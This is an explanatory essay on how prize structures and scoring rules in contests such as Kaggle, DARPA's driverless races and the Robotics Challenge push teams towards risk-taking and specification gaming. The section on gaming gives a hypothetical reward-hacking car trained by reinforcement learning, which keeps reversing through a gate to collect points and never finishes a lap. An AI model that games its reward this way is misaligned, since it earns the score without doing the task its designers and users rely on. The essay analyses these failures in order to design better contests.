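# How Competitions Shape Risk-Taking and Specification Gaming in Autonomous Systems

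## What a contest rewards: prizes, scoring rules and gaming

A challenge league is a contest, often repeated, that ranks teams' autonomous systems or AI models by published rules. Examples include the driverless vehicle races held by DARPA, the US military's research agency; RoboCup, a yearly tournament for football-playing robots; and the prediction contests on Kaggle, a website where companies and public bodies post a data set and offer money for the most accurate model. Organisers want a league to speed progress by getting many teams to work on one hard problem at once, and to show who is ahead. But the pressure to win sometimes leads teams, or the systems they train, to take gambles and shortcuts that nobody would accept from a car on a public road or a program with access to a company's files. Whether this happens depends largely on exactly what the rules reward.

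People often confuse a contest's scoring rule with its prize structure. The scoring rule is the formula or procedure that turns an entrant's behaviour into points or a rank. It may count seconds, goals, correct predictions, money in an account or judges' votes. The prize structure is how rewards depend on those results. A league can give everything to the winner, pay something for each rank, or pay everyone who passes a threshold. A race timed in the same way can use any of the three, and a sensible team would drive it differently under each, as the arithmetic below shows.

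Engineers now train some of an entrant's behaviour instead of writing all of it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. In self-play, it practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as code, files or email. A program trained on a score gets no reward for doing what the organisers intended but left out of the scoring rule, which is one reason the rule's wording matters more for these entrants than for a human athlete.

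Organisers' most common defence is a hidden test set, meaning evaluation data that entrants cannot see. On Kaggle, entrants submit predictions for a whole test file, and Kaggle scores one part of it for a leaderboard, a public ranking that updates as entries arrive. It withholds the score on the other part until the end and uses that score for the final ranking. Entrants know how large each part is but not which rows belong to it. In the Heritage Health Prize, which paid $500,000, the split was 30% public and 70% private. Withholding part of the data guards against overfitting to the leaderboard, where a team tunes its entry to the particular data behind the ranking and gets a score that exceeds its performance elsewhere. This defence fails if there is leakage, meaning that information about the correct answers reaches entrants by a route the organisers did not intend. Lemus and Marshall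 (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, examined 57 large Kaggle contests and found a correlation of 0.99 between public and private scores. That figure covers all submissions, good and bad, so it is weak evidence about the order of the top few. In about a fifth of the contests, the eventual winner was outside the top three on the public leaderboard at the close.

### Paying by rank

The economic theory of contests started with the study of pay within firms. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, pointed out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not triple that day. They explained the raise as a prize that motivates employees at lower levels to work for the promotion, so it need not match what the president produces.

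Their basic model has two workers. Each chooses a level of skill or effort, μ, at a cost C(μ) that climbs faster the higher μ goes. Output is μ plus luck, and the luck averages zero and is independent between the two. Whoever produces more gets W₁ and the other gets W₂, whatever the margin. Each worker then raises μ until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

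The left side is the marginal cost of effort. On the right, g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. It measures roughly how often luck leaves them so close that a little more effort decides who wins. Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, while the general level of the prizes affects only whether anyone enters. A noisier contest has a smaller g(0), so it needs a wider gap to produce the same effort.

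Lazear and Rosen then showed that when firms compete for workers, the gap between prizes settles where the marginal cost of effort equals the value of the extra output. A piece rate, which pays a fixed sum per unit produced, gives the same result, as does a fixed standard with one payment above it and a lower one below. Lazear and Rosen argued that firms might still prefer ranking because it often costs less to see who did better than to measure how well each worker did. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, by Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey, gives a further reason. Ranking does better than the best individual contracts when a shock common to all the contestants is large enough, but worse when there is no such shock. Robot contests seem to suit ranking for both reasons, since every team faces the same weather and the same untried course, and nobody knows beforehand what a good time would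 be.

The equivalence assumes, however, that workers are equally able and indifferent to risk, and that they do not collude. A footnote adds the assumption that workers cannot choose how variable their output is. This is the one that matters for challenge leagues, because teams in a robot race can make that choice by setting the top speed or skipping a safety check. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) keeps the Lazear and Rosen set-up but lets contestants choose the spread of their results as well as the average. The only equilibrium then has too much risk and little effort. Hvide proposed giving the top prize to the most moderate output, which would hold risk down and effort up. A race organiser would probably not adopt that, but his proposal shows that the problem lies in the rule that the highest score wins.

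### A safe entry and a risky one

In a simple example, a team can enter either a safe system that always scores 10 or a risky one that scores 14 with probability 0.3 and otherwise crashes and scores 0. Tied teams split the prize.

If the league pays by the point, the safe entry is the better choice because it averages 10 points and the risky one averages 4.2. The table shows each entry's average share of the prize if the league pays only the winner.

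| Field | What the others do | Safe entry | Risky entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | play safe | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 3 teams | play safe | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 4 teams | play safe | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 10 teams | play safe | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 4 teams | all gamble | 0.343 | 0.250 |

If all its rivals play safe, a safe entry ties with them and collects 1/n of the prize, while a gambler wins outright 30% of the time, so gambling is the better choice with four or more teams. But in a field of four, if all three rivals gamble, they all crash with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and the team that stayed safe wins the prize. Neither "everyone safe" nor "everyone risky" is therefore stable, and the teams settle into a mix where each gambles about 45% of the time.

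Under these rules, the average score falls from 10 to about 7.4, and at least one team crashes in nearly four out of five contests, but the average winning score rises from 10 to about 11.7. The rules therefore suit an organiser who wants one spectacular demonstration more than one who wants to know whether the technology is dependable.

Changing the prize structure can change whether teams gamble, even if the scoring rule stays the same. If the league pays the top three of its four teams, a team facing safe rivals has a 75% chance of a prize if it plays safe and 30% if it gambles. If the league instead pays every team that reaches 10 points, everyone plays safe, but if the threshold is 12, everyone gambles because safe play can't score that high.

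So far, a team that crashes has lost only its chance at the prize. Suppose the prize is $1 million and the team must also replace equipment wrecked in a crash. In the field of four, if the rivals play safe, playing safe is worth $250,000 and gambling is worth $300,000 minus 70% of the repair bill. Gambling is therefore worth less than playing safe once the bill exceeds about $71,000. A $50,000 bill reduces gambling from 45% of the time to about 16%. With ten teams, the break-even bill is about $286,000. Above roughly $429,000, gambling isn't worthwhile against any number of safe rivals.

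The cost of a crash changes a team's calculation only if the team bears it. It has no effect if bystanders or the sponsor pay, or if the crash happens in a simulator. In a winner-take-all contest, an organiser can't fix this by deducting points for crashing, because a crashed entry has already lost and scoring minus 5 makes it no worse off. A deterrent would need to be separate from the ranking, such as a fine or exclusion from the next round.

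### More rivals, steeper prizes

The example treats the teams as equals. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) used a very similar model with strong and weak contestants who don't know each other's type. In one of their cases, the two types are equally common, and a gamble succeeds with probability 0.25 for the strong and 0.2 for the weak. With two contestants, everyone plays safe and a strong one wins 75% of the time. A weak contestant that plays safe can win only by splitting the prize with another weak one, but its expected share is 0.25, compared with 0.2 from gambling. With three contestants, that expected share falls to 1/12, so the weak gamble, and a strong contestant wins only about 66% of the time under the model's payoffs. With an unlimited number of contestants, everyone gambles and the figure falls to 5/9, or about 56%. Raising the average quality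 of the contestants can also make a strong one less likely to win.

A contest with a bigger and better field may pick out the best entrant less reliably, which matters when contests are used as measurements. Hvide and Kristiansen had research tournaments in mind among other things, and noted that these usually carry one large prize and that the sponsor often goes on to buy from the winner. Their result shows that a larger field can make the ranking worse for chosen numbers, but not that it always does.

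*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory test of whether people behave this way, with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a probability distribution by placing 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, keeping the average score to 9 at most. The computer then drew a score from each student's distribution and ranked the group. All the groups of four competed for the same total prize money, divided in different ways. The standard deviation of the chosen distributions was 9.16 when the winner took nearly everything and 3.79 when everyone but the last got the same amount. With a single large prize, it rose from 6.20 in groups of two to 9.16 in groups of four.

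Fang and colleagues also tripled the two-player contest to six players and three prizes, which kept each player's chance of winning at one half. Their theory predicted that the spread would rise, but it did not. The experiment therefore supports the idea that scarce prizes drive risk-taking, but gives much less support to the idea that adding competitors does so by itself. The students also gambled somewhat less than the theory predicted under the winner-take-all prize. They could widen the spread without lowering the average, which a robot team usually can't do.

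Evidence from outside the laboratory is less tightly controlled. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) modelled a contestant who works faster and so makes more mistakes. The same trade-off appears in models of AI laboratories racing each other, and a robot's operator faces it when working against the clock. They tested the model on biathlon, in which athletes ski hard, then shoot, and ski a 150-metre penalty loop for each miss. In 130 World Cup races, athletes skied the stretch before the last shooting round faster when rivals were close by, and faster skiing was associated with more misses. Gürtler and colleagues allowed for differences between athletes and between races, but the rivals were not placed at random, and a skier in a tight group may go faster for reasons other than choosing to take a risk.

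Contestants also differ in how they respond to competition. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 755 software contests with random assignment and found that most entrants did worse when there were more rivals, while the most skilled did better. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) shows in a model that contestants who overrate their own ability may take less risk than rational ones, because they think they are ahead and have less need of luck, and that they may then work harder.

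### Three things people call gaming

Risk-taking, as used so far, means choosing a strategy with more variable results, or a higher chance of damage, than an available alternative. Gaming, by contrast, means pursuing a score in ways that no longer serve its purpose. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control. In its popular version, the law states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, lap times tell you something about how well a car drives itself, but they stop being a good measure once teams will do anything to lower them.

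Specification gaming is scoring well on an objective as written without achieving what its designers wanted. Reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI system, such as exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it. Whether behavior counts as either depends on what the designers wanted, which people can dispute afterwards.

In everyday use, "gaming" covers at least three situations. A simulated race for driverless cars might award a point for each gate a car passes through and have no rule about contact.

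One team studies the published course, sees that nearly every bend goes left, and builds a car that is very good at left turns and poor at right ones. The team is deliberately designing to the rules and may well say so openly. Every engineer with a deadline does this to some extent. It becomes specification gaming if the organisers wanted a car that could drive anywhere.

A second team trains its car by reinforcement learning, with points as the reward. The car learns to keep reversing back through the first gate and crossing it again, and never completes a lap. This learned behaviour, an example of reward hacking, exploits a flaw in the scoring program. Nobody chose it, and the team may be as surprised as the organisers.

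The last team's car shoves its rivals off the track, drives the whole course and wins. The scoring program has worked as intended. The strategy is legal in the contest but would be unsafe outside it. The gambler in the worked example is the same kind of case, because its entry breaks no rule and exploits no bug.

The distinction matters because each case needs a different remedy. Varying the course or keeping it secret deals with the left-turning car. The reversing car calls for fixing the scoring program, and probably for having someone watch the replays instead of reading the totals. For the car that shoves, either the rules must penalize contact or the organizers must acknowledge that winning this race is not evidence of fitness for the road. Calling all of these cases "gaming" tends to suggest dishonesty, which fits few of them, and makes a badly written rule look like a fault in the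 machine.

### Showing that the contest caused it

For any contest, we can ask what the prizes and scoring rule rewarded, what the entrants or their systems did, and what evidence shows that the contest caused that behavior.

A contest's rulebook usually states what it rewards, and footage, logs and results show much of what the competitors did. It is harder to tell whether the rewards caused the behaviour. If a robot falls over in a final with a large prize, the prize may have pushed the team to hurry, or robots of that generation may have fallen over every day in the laboratory without being filmed. Bold teams may also be more likely to enter contests, and spectacular failures are more likely to be remembered. Separating these explanations would require the same teams to do the same task with the same machines, for no prize or under a different scoring rule. Contests rarely include such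 a comparison, because an organiser with the money for one big event has little reason to stage a second, less exciting one.

Lemus and Marshall set up 44 Kaggle contests for students at the University of Illinois and chose at random which half would show a public leaderboard. The contests were otherwise the same. Those with a leaderboard drew more submissions and reached higher top scores, and because the choice was random, we can attribute both differences to the leaderboard. The experiment did not measure whether a leaderboard also leads people to game the scoring.

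A rule change can sometimes substitute for a randomised experiment. In 2011 NASCAR, the American stock-car racing body, made each driver choose a single national series in which to compete for the season championship. Drivers from the top series, many of whom had also raced regularly in the developmental series, could no longer win the developmental title. Yaskewich (2017), in *Heterogeneous Ability and Risk Taking in a Rank-Order Tournament*, used the change to examine whether the developmental series' own drivers became less aggressive without those rivals for the championship. Such designs are weaker than randomised trials because other things also change between seasons, but they do allow researchers to compare racing under different incentives.

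Unlike a human driver, a trained system can be copied exactly or trained again from the same starting point, so researchers can change one line of the scoring rule and compare the results. If a simulated car shoves its rivals when contact carries no penalty and stops doing so when contact loses points, that is close to proof that the rule caused the shoving. Researchers who observe only one final, under one set of rules, can at best show that the behaviour fits the incentive.

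## DARPA's driverless vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

In 2003 DARPA decided to offer cash prizes for driverless ground vehicles. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but the technology was far from ready. DARPA held two races across the Mojave Desert, called the Grand Challenges, and then an Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air base in California.

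| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | about 55 miles of streets |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prizes | $1 million, winner only | $2 million, winner only | $2 million, $1 million, $500,000 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, of which 4 within the limit | 6 |

### The desert races

The prize for the desert race was for the fastest vehicle to finish within the time limit. The February 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* set the limit at six hours. After comments from prospective entrants, the April version raised it to ten, and DARPA took over supervising the vehicles on the course. A team still had to average about 14 mph to win.

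No vehicle came close to finishing the 2004 race. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) put the best distance at about 7 miles and quoted *Scientific American*'s account, in which the leading vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, took a hairpin bend a little too fast. Another crashed into a fence, one went into reverse after encountering some sagebrush, and some never moved. The speed at the hairpin might be seen as a failed gamble, but most of these vehicles probably could not have finished at any speed.

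For the 2005 race, DARPA doubled the prize and set a speed limit for every stretch of the route, from 10 mph on dangerous sections to 40 mph on a dry lake bed. Teams received the route two hours before they started. Driving at the limit throughout would have taken about six hours, and the winner took 6 hours 53 minutes. Driving more boldly could therefore have saved the winner less than an hour, while one mistake could have ended its race. In many places, a vehicle that left the centre of the track sank into soft sand, and the last pass had a sheer drop on one side.

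Slowing down probably improved a team's chance of winning in 2005, even with a winner-take-all prize and 23 starters. The best vehicle of the year before had covered only 5% of the course, so a team that finished would beat most of the field. The worked example in the previous section differs because it assumed a safe entry that always scored 10, which no team in 2005 had. Eighteen vehicles stopped short, after 1 to 81 miles, but DARPA's results do not give the reasons, so it is unclear how many were going too fast.

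Stanford University won with Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg. Before the race, the team described its goal as finishing within the allotted time. It measured progress by the average distance between failures that required a human driver to step in. That distance was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles by July 2005, and Stanley completed its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without such a failure. In qualifying, Stanley was the only vehicle to clear all 50 gates in every run and hit nothing, though it was not the fastest.

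During the race, Stanley's software repeatedly computed three speeds and drove at the lowest. The path planner set the first from DARPA's speed limits and lowered it for swerves. A health monitor set the second, which dropped if satellite positioning was lost or a critical system failed. The third fell on slopes steeper than five degrees and whenever the shaking passed a set level, then rose gradually with distance driven.

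According to Stavens, Hoffmann and Thrun (2007), the team set the trade-off between shock and speed by supervised learning rather than by hand. In supervised learning, a program fits its settings to examples, in this case of a person driving. The resulting rule set Stanley's speed for nearly 20% of the race, more than any other constraint except DARPA's limits. None of the three speeds depended on the standings. The biathletes whom Gürtler and colleagues studied skied faster when rivals were close, but Stanley could not do the same because the team had decided how much risk to take before the start.

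Stanford made a late decision to race without a radar that slowed Stanley to 25 mph if it detected a possible obstacle beyond the range of the lasers. The radar's software driver had sometimes stalled its computer during qualifying, which would be a good reason to drop the sensor on any road. The team also judged that large obstacles were unlikely on the fast sections and that the camera would probably detect any that were there. That judgment depended more on what DARPA was likely to put on a racecourse.

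### Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles

Carnegie Mellon entered two vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander. In May 2005, *Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm Robot Will Run Time Trials* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2005) said the team aimed to have two machines on the starting line and one in the winner's circle. Two months later, in *Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm Robot Makes Unprecedented 200-Mile Autonomous Run*, Watzman (2005) quoted the team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker: "To finish first, you must first finish."

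Whittaker described the race plan the day after the event, in Carnegie Mellon Today's *Sandstorm and H1ghlander Take Second and Third in DARPA Grand Challenge*. Sandstorm was to "creep for a reliable finish", well below its peak abilities, while H1ghlander was supposed to win by half an hour. The university therefore ran its vehicles at deliberately different paces, which can reasonably be called a hedge, although Whittaker did not use the word. He was speaking after a defeat, when a modest plan for Sandstorm made second place look better. He also called H1ghlander's plan a cruise to an easy win, which suggests that the team did not consider it much of a gamble.

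This kind of hedging makes sense even for an owner who cares only about the prize. Suppose an owner in the earlier example enters two vehicles against two safe rivals. The owner earns 50% of the prize on average with two safe vehicles, 51% with two independent gambles, and about 53% with one of each.

The cautious vehicle, Sandstorm, did better, finishing in 7 hours 5 minutes, less than 12 minutes behind Stanley. H1ghlander was still ahead on the course after five hours, but it was short of power on the climbs and took 7 hours 14 minutes. It lost because it lacked power, not because it crashed, so the result is poor evidence that its faster plan was too risky. Stanford had only one vehicle, so it couldn't spread its risk this way and relied on adjusting Stanley's speed to the terrain.

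### Adding the traffic code

When DARPA (2006) announced the Urban Challenge, it asked for vehicles that could "safely complete" a 60-mile course in under six hours. It also offered prizes for second and third place, which it later doubled. DARPA received 89 applications, invited 35 teams to a qualifying event, and chose 11 for the final on 3 November 2007. For the first time, the robots had to deal with one another and with dozens of Ford Tauruses that DARPA's staff drove as traffic.

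*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), a joint paper by members of two of the teams, describes the final as a race against time over three missions, in which DARPA converted dangerous or mistaken driving into time penalties. DARPA (2014) later wrote that teams earned points for completion time and for following California's driving rules. On either account, teams still had reason to be quick, but breaking the traffic code now counted against them.

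A team may decide to accept a time penalty rather than drive more cautiously. In *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, an eyewitness report for a defence news site, Oren recalled overhearing a Carnegie Mellon team member say over the radio that the judges could penalise the car for aggressiveness and the team should turn it up anyway. Oren was paraphrasing from memory. The leaders were then running close to the posted limit of 25 mph, and according to Oren none of the leading teams committed a major violation.

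Besides imposing penalties, DARPA monitored the robots and could stop them. A chase car followed each robot, and its driver could pause the robot by radio or, in extreme cases, kill its engine. A paused robot could continue once the way was clear, but a team had to recover one with a dead engine. Race control could also stop every vehicle on the course at once. An aircraft circled overhead all day so that officials could replay incidents that ground staff reported and decide whether the driving had been unsafe.

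Five of the eleven vehicles left the course early. Oren reports that DARPA removed two of them, from Team AnnieWAY and Intelligent Vehicle Systems, for going too slowly and holding up traffic. A 12-ton truck called TerraMax sat still for twenty minutes during a parking task, then accelerated over a kerb towards a building before DARPA stopped it. The other two, from the University of Central Florida and Team CarOLO, left after repeated blockages and inappropriate movements. Teams therefore risked elimination for extreme caution as well as for recklessness.

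Stanford's new car, Junior, crossed the line first, with Carnegie Mellon's Boss a minute behind. DARPA then adjusted the times for staggered starts and stoppages, and Boss won with an average speed of about 14 mph, compared with Junior's 13. Virginia Tech came third. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came fourth and won no money, as Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money* reported.

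### The MIT–Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the final, MIT's Talos, a Land Rover, hit Cornell University's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe. Both cars were on their second mission and were joining a one-way circuit from a side road. The collision caused minor scrapes, and both cars went on to finish. Fletcher and colleagues, from the two teams, used both cars' logs to work out what had happened.

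Skynet reached the junction first. Its software modelled the lane as straight-sided shapes around DARPA's map points, and on this sharp turn the shape left out much of the real road. Concrete barriers filled a good part of the area inside the shape. The planner could only use paths inside the shape, so small errors in the laser readings were enough for it to fail to find a way through, and the car braked. Then the software matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and registered an obstacle that did not exist. It deleted the obstacle after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked and started a recovery routine. Skynet reversed towards the stop line.

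Meanwhile Talos was coming up behind Skynet's chase car. A bug in Talos's map-drawing code made the lane on its map about 3 metres too wide on the left, so its planner found room to go round the chase car instead of queuing behind it. Talos stopped when Skynet backed onto the spot Talos was heading for. When Skynet moved forward again, Talos drove up to the stop line, where its software checked for traffic from the left and found none.

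Talos then pulled out to the left of Skynet. Talos's obstacle detector reported an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, because at lower speeds the changing viewpoint could make a wall or barrier appear to move. Skynet was below that threshold, so the detector reported it as a cluster of static objects. The planner chose a path between this cluster and the left lane boundary, followed by a right turn to line up with the circuit, which would have taken Talos past Skynet if Skynet had stayed still.

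At about the same moment, a small change in the laser data caused Skynet's planner to treat its path as clear, and Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres per second. The planner did not account for Talos, which was outside the lane shape and not in Skynet's path. The lasers on Skynet's sides could not measure speed, and the software began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the impact.

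Talos's planner lost its last safe path 550 milliseconds before contact. Its emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible while keeping the steering from that last path, which turned right towards Skynet. DARPA paused Talos 150 milliseconds later, too late to prevent the collision.

### Did racing cause the crash?

Talos passed the chase car because of the bug in its lane map, not because it was in its overtaking mode. Oren thought that MIT had turned up Talos's speed for the later missions and that this was getting it into trouble, but the logs do not support that explanation. Talos was moving at about 1.5 metres per second, roughly a brisk walk, when it and Skynet touched. A faster Skynet might have avoided the crash, because Talos would have registered it as a moving vehicle above 3 metres per second and given way.

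Fletcher and colleagues listed seven factors that contributed to the collision between MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet, four in Talos and three in Skynet. They attributed all but the lane bug to hard trade-offs in perception and planning, and most would arise without a prize. Skynet stuttered at the same corner several times that day, and its blockage routine ran ten times in six hours. About an hour and a half earlier, Talos had hit CarOLO's slow-moving car, Caroline, after treating it as a stationary object. Later, Talos turned across the path of a University of Pennsylvania team's car that was creeping into a junction. Cornell and MIT had also made opposite choices about the same noisy data. Cornell's software identified objects early and sometimes detected ones that weren't there, while MIT's required a strong signal and missed slow cars.

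Until June 2007, MIT's software had classified objects as vehicles or non-vehicles. Then, in one run, it lost track of a car at a junction and picked it up again as a new arrival, so MIT's vehicle went out of turn. The team switched to the simpler categories of static and moving. After the race, Fletcher and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data. It found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and reported vehicles that were not there. This suggests that detecting vehicles was difficult even without a deadline.

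The contest contributed to the collision in at least one way. Fletcher and colleagues wrote that both teams had tuned their cars to get inside the lane quickly, for situations like a qualifying test in which the cars had to merge through heavy oncoming traffic between concrete barriers. The circuit where they collided was one-way and had no oncoming traffic, but both planners still gave the lane boundaries priority over keeping a distance from other cars. This resembles overfitting to a leaderboard more than risk-taking, because behavior that helped the cars qualify was unsuited to the one-way circuit. A car meant for ordinary two-way roads would sometimes need the same behavior, so even this factor isn't purely a product of the race.

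The case for time pressure is weaker. Fletcher and colleagues called the lane bug a test-coverage issue and did not blame the deadline, though a team with another six months might have found it. When Skynet was stuck, its recovery routine widened the lane and then ignored progressively larger obstacles. That suits a contest that removes vehicles for blocking the road, but any driverless car needs some way of getting unstuck. Nobody repeated the encounter with the same two cars outside a race, so the prize may have had some influence, but the logs are enough to explain the collision without it.

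### A team that was not trying to win

MIT's team leader, John Leonard, maintained that winning had never been part of the plan, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, written during a later DARPA contest. The contest models in the previous section, by contrast, assume that entrants want the prize. The team wanted its vehicle, Talos, to rely on its own sensors instead of following the detailed map DARPA supplied. Talos lost time as a result, and at one point it left the road and spent several minutes in the weeds.

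MIT's software detected the lanes from paint and kerbs and then reconciled them with DARPA's map file, according to Fletcher and colleagues, so *Popular Science* overstated the choice when it reported that MIT did without the map altogether. Leonard's remark also came after the team had finished without winning a prize, which gave him a reason to say that it had other goals. But MIT had committed to the approach before the race. Talos carried more sensors than any other entrant, according to the webcast's commentators, and needed 40 processor cores and a rooftop air conditioner to handle the data. A team that cared only about the $2 million would probably have made more use of the map.

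## The DARPA Robotics Challenge: time pressure, falls and operator error

In 2012, DARPA started the Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could work in disaster areas too dangerous for people. DARPA had in mind the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, where radiation made it hard for responders to assess the damage and the robots they sent in were of little use. A trial round took place in December 2013 and the final on 5 and 6 June 2015 in Pomona, California. Human operators controlled the robots by radio, out of sight of the course, so the contest also tested the operators. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) collects the organisers' official account and reports by many of the teams.

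### Eight points in an hour

Each robot had one hour to drive a small utility vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross some rubble and climb a flight of stairs. Each completed task earned one point. Teams had one run on each of two days, and only the better run counted. DARPA broke ties by the time at which each team scored its last point. It ignored any time after that so that teams wouldn't give up early to protect a good time. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $500,000.

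Under this rule, an extra task was worth more than any amount of time saved. But time was still tight. DARPA (2014) had announced that speed would count for more than in the trial round and that teams would have about one hour for everything, instead of four. Three months before the final, one of the eventual prizewinners could complete only about two tasks in an hour of testing. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, so the tie-break decided which prize each of them got.

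| Place | Team | How its robot moved | Points | Time | Route through the rubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | two legs, with wheels at the knees | 8 | 44:28 | debris |
| 2 | IHMC Robotics | two legs (Atlas) | 8 | 50:26 | rough terrain |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue | four limbs with tracks | 8 | 55:15 | debris |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue | legs with wheels | 7 | 34:00 | debris |
| 5 | RoboSimian | limbs and wheels | 7 | 47:59 | debris |
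| 6 | MIT | two legs (Atlas) | 7 | 50:25 | rough terrain |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | two legs (Atlas) | 7 | 56:06 | rough terrain |

Atlas is a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics made and DARPA supplied to several teams. IHMC is a research institute in Florida, and KAIST is a South Korean university.

If a robot fell or got stuck, its team could ask for a reset and reposition it on the course, but the run could not resume for at least ten minutes. According to New Atlas, the reset represented sending in a second robot to replace the first, so the robot also had to start the task again. A single reset would have put KAIST behind IHMC and cost it $1 million. One would also have pushed IHMC past the one-hour limit, so IHMC would have lost at least its last point. A fall could also break the robot. MIT's robot lost the use of a forearm on the first day, had to skip the cutting task, and did worse on the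 second day because the damage was hard to repair.

Robots fell 26 times over the two days, more than once for every two runs. Only one robot got up again without people lifting it.

### Two teams from Carnegie Mellon

That robot was CHIMP, the entry of Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue team. It weighed about 200 kg, had tank-like tracks on all four limbs, and could stand still without actively balancing. Carnegie Mellon also competed in a joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute, WPI-CMU, which used an Atlas robot called WARNER. CHIMP fell in the final and WARNER did not, although CHIMP should have been the steadier of the two, because an Atlas is top-heavy and has to balance all the time.

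CHIMP's team and WPI-CMU disagreed about why CHIMP fell. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who were members of WPI-CMU, gives this dispute as one reason for studying the contest. By their account, CHIMP's operators tried to go as fast as possible, while WPI-CMU aimed only for points and finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit. One claim in the dispute was that CHIMP would have stayed up, and performed more consistently, if it had gone as slowly as WPI-CMU's robot, WARNER.

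Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *No Falls, No Resets* that WPI-CMU planned to be slow because they expected the other Atlas teams to hurry and break their robots. WARNER took a 40-centimetre step every four seconds, although its software could reliably walk about four times as fast. The slow pace let an operator pause the robot at any point in a step.

The team also wrote software to predict falls. It used the position and speed of the robot's centre of mass to calculate a point on the ground showing where the robot's weight was heading. It then shifted this point to allow for any outside force it detected, such as a wall pushing back against an arm. If the point came too near the edge of the area under the feet, the program froze the arms and kept the robot balancing until an operator could intervene. On the second day, WARNER's right forearm failed just as the robot started cutting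 the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards, but the program froze the arms and the operators recovered the robot without a fall.

WARNER completed seven tasks on each day. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that it missed the cutting task both times, once because of a program design error and once because of a problem with the forearm. Its team was the only one to attempt every task over the two days without a fall or a reset.

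*Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Spice, 2015) reports that CHIMP completed all eight tasks on the first day, which put it in the lead overnight and eventually won it third prize. According to the CHIMP team's chapter in Spenko and colleagues, the robot caught an arm on the vehicle during that run and took eight and a half minutes to free itself. At the door, its operators took over manual control. Its arms were stretched out in front and its knees were sagging, and when the operators made a small correction to the knees, the robot tipped forward and fell halfway through the doorway.

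The crew on the course began preparing for a reset, but the operators tried to get CHIMP up remotely. It was ready to continue nine and a half minutes after the fall, so this saved very little time compared with a reset. Later, CHIMP kept slipping off the top stair because of dust. It got up the stairs on the third attempt, after the operators halved its speed.

CHIMP did worse on the second day, running out of time with tasks undone. Spice wrote that it avoided any major missteps, but Atkeson and colleagues understood that it had lost its radio link during several tasks and crashed the car. CHIMP's team traced the trouble to its own network software, which had worked with the six operator stations the team used in practice but failed with the eight it used at the final.

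The placings alone don't show that hurrying helped, even though CHIMP's hurried team came third and the more careful WPI-CMU came seventh. CHIMP lost 18 minutes to the snag on the vehicle and the fall. If a slower approach had avoided both, it could have spent 18 minutes more on everything else and finished at the same time. WPI-CMU's pace did matter, because it would still have come fourth if it had completed eight tasks in 56:06. But it also lost DARPA's radio link for at least six minutes on the second day, while WARNER stood in front of the stairs. With the link up and a working forearm, it might have been competing with IHMC for second place.

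None of this settles the dispute, because the robots differed in almost every respect and each had only two runs. The organisers wrote that chance played a significant part and that ten or more runs per team would have given more confidence in the ranking. CHIMP's team also described its priorities differently from Atkeson and colleagues. It noted that time counted only in a tie, so it had worked first on getting CHIMP to do every task and then on getting the total time under an hour.

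### How the clock affected operators

After the contest, Atkeson and colleagues asked all the teams what had gone wrong and why. All of the top six teams made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a reset or long delay, or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that trying to work quickly caused problems for the operators. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving fast, and they believed that none moved fast enough to lose control.

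The organisers' account is consistent with this. Most teams kept each robot's weight safely over its feet at all times. An ordinary person could finish the course in about two minutes, and the winner took about 20 times as long. IHMC's robot was moving for only 35% of its second run. For much of the rest, its operators were working out what was happening and deciding what to do. Teams could therefore save more time by deciding faster than by making their robots move faster, so it makes sense that haste would lead to bad commands.

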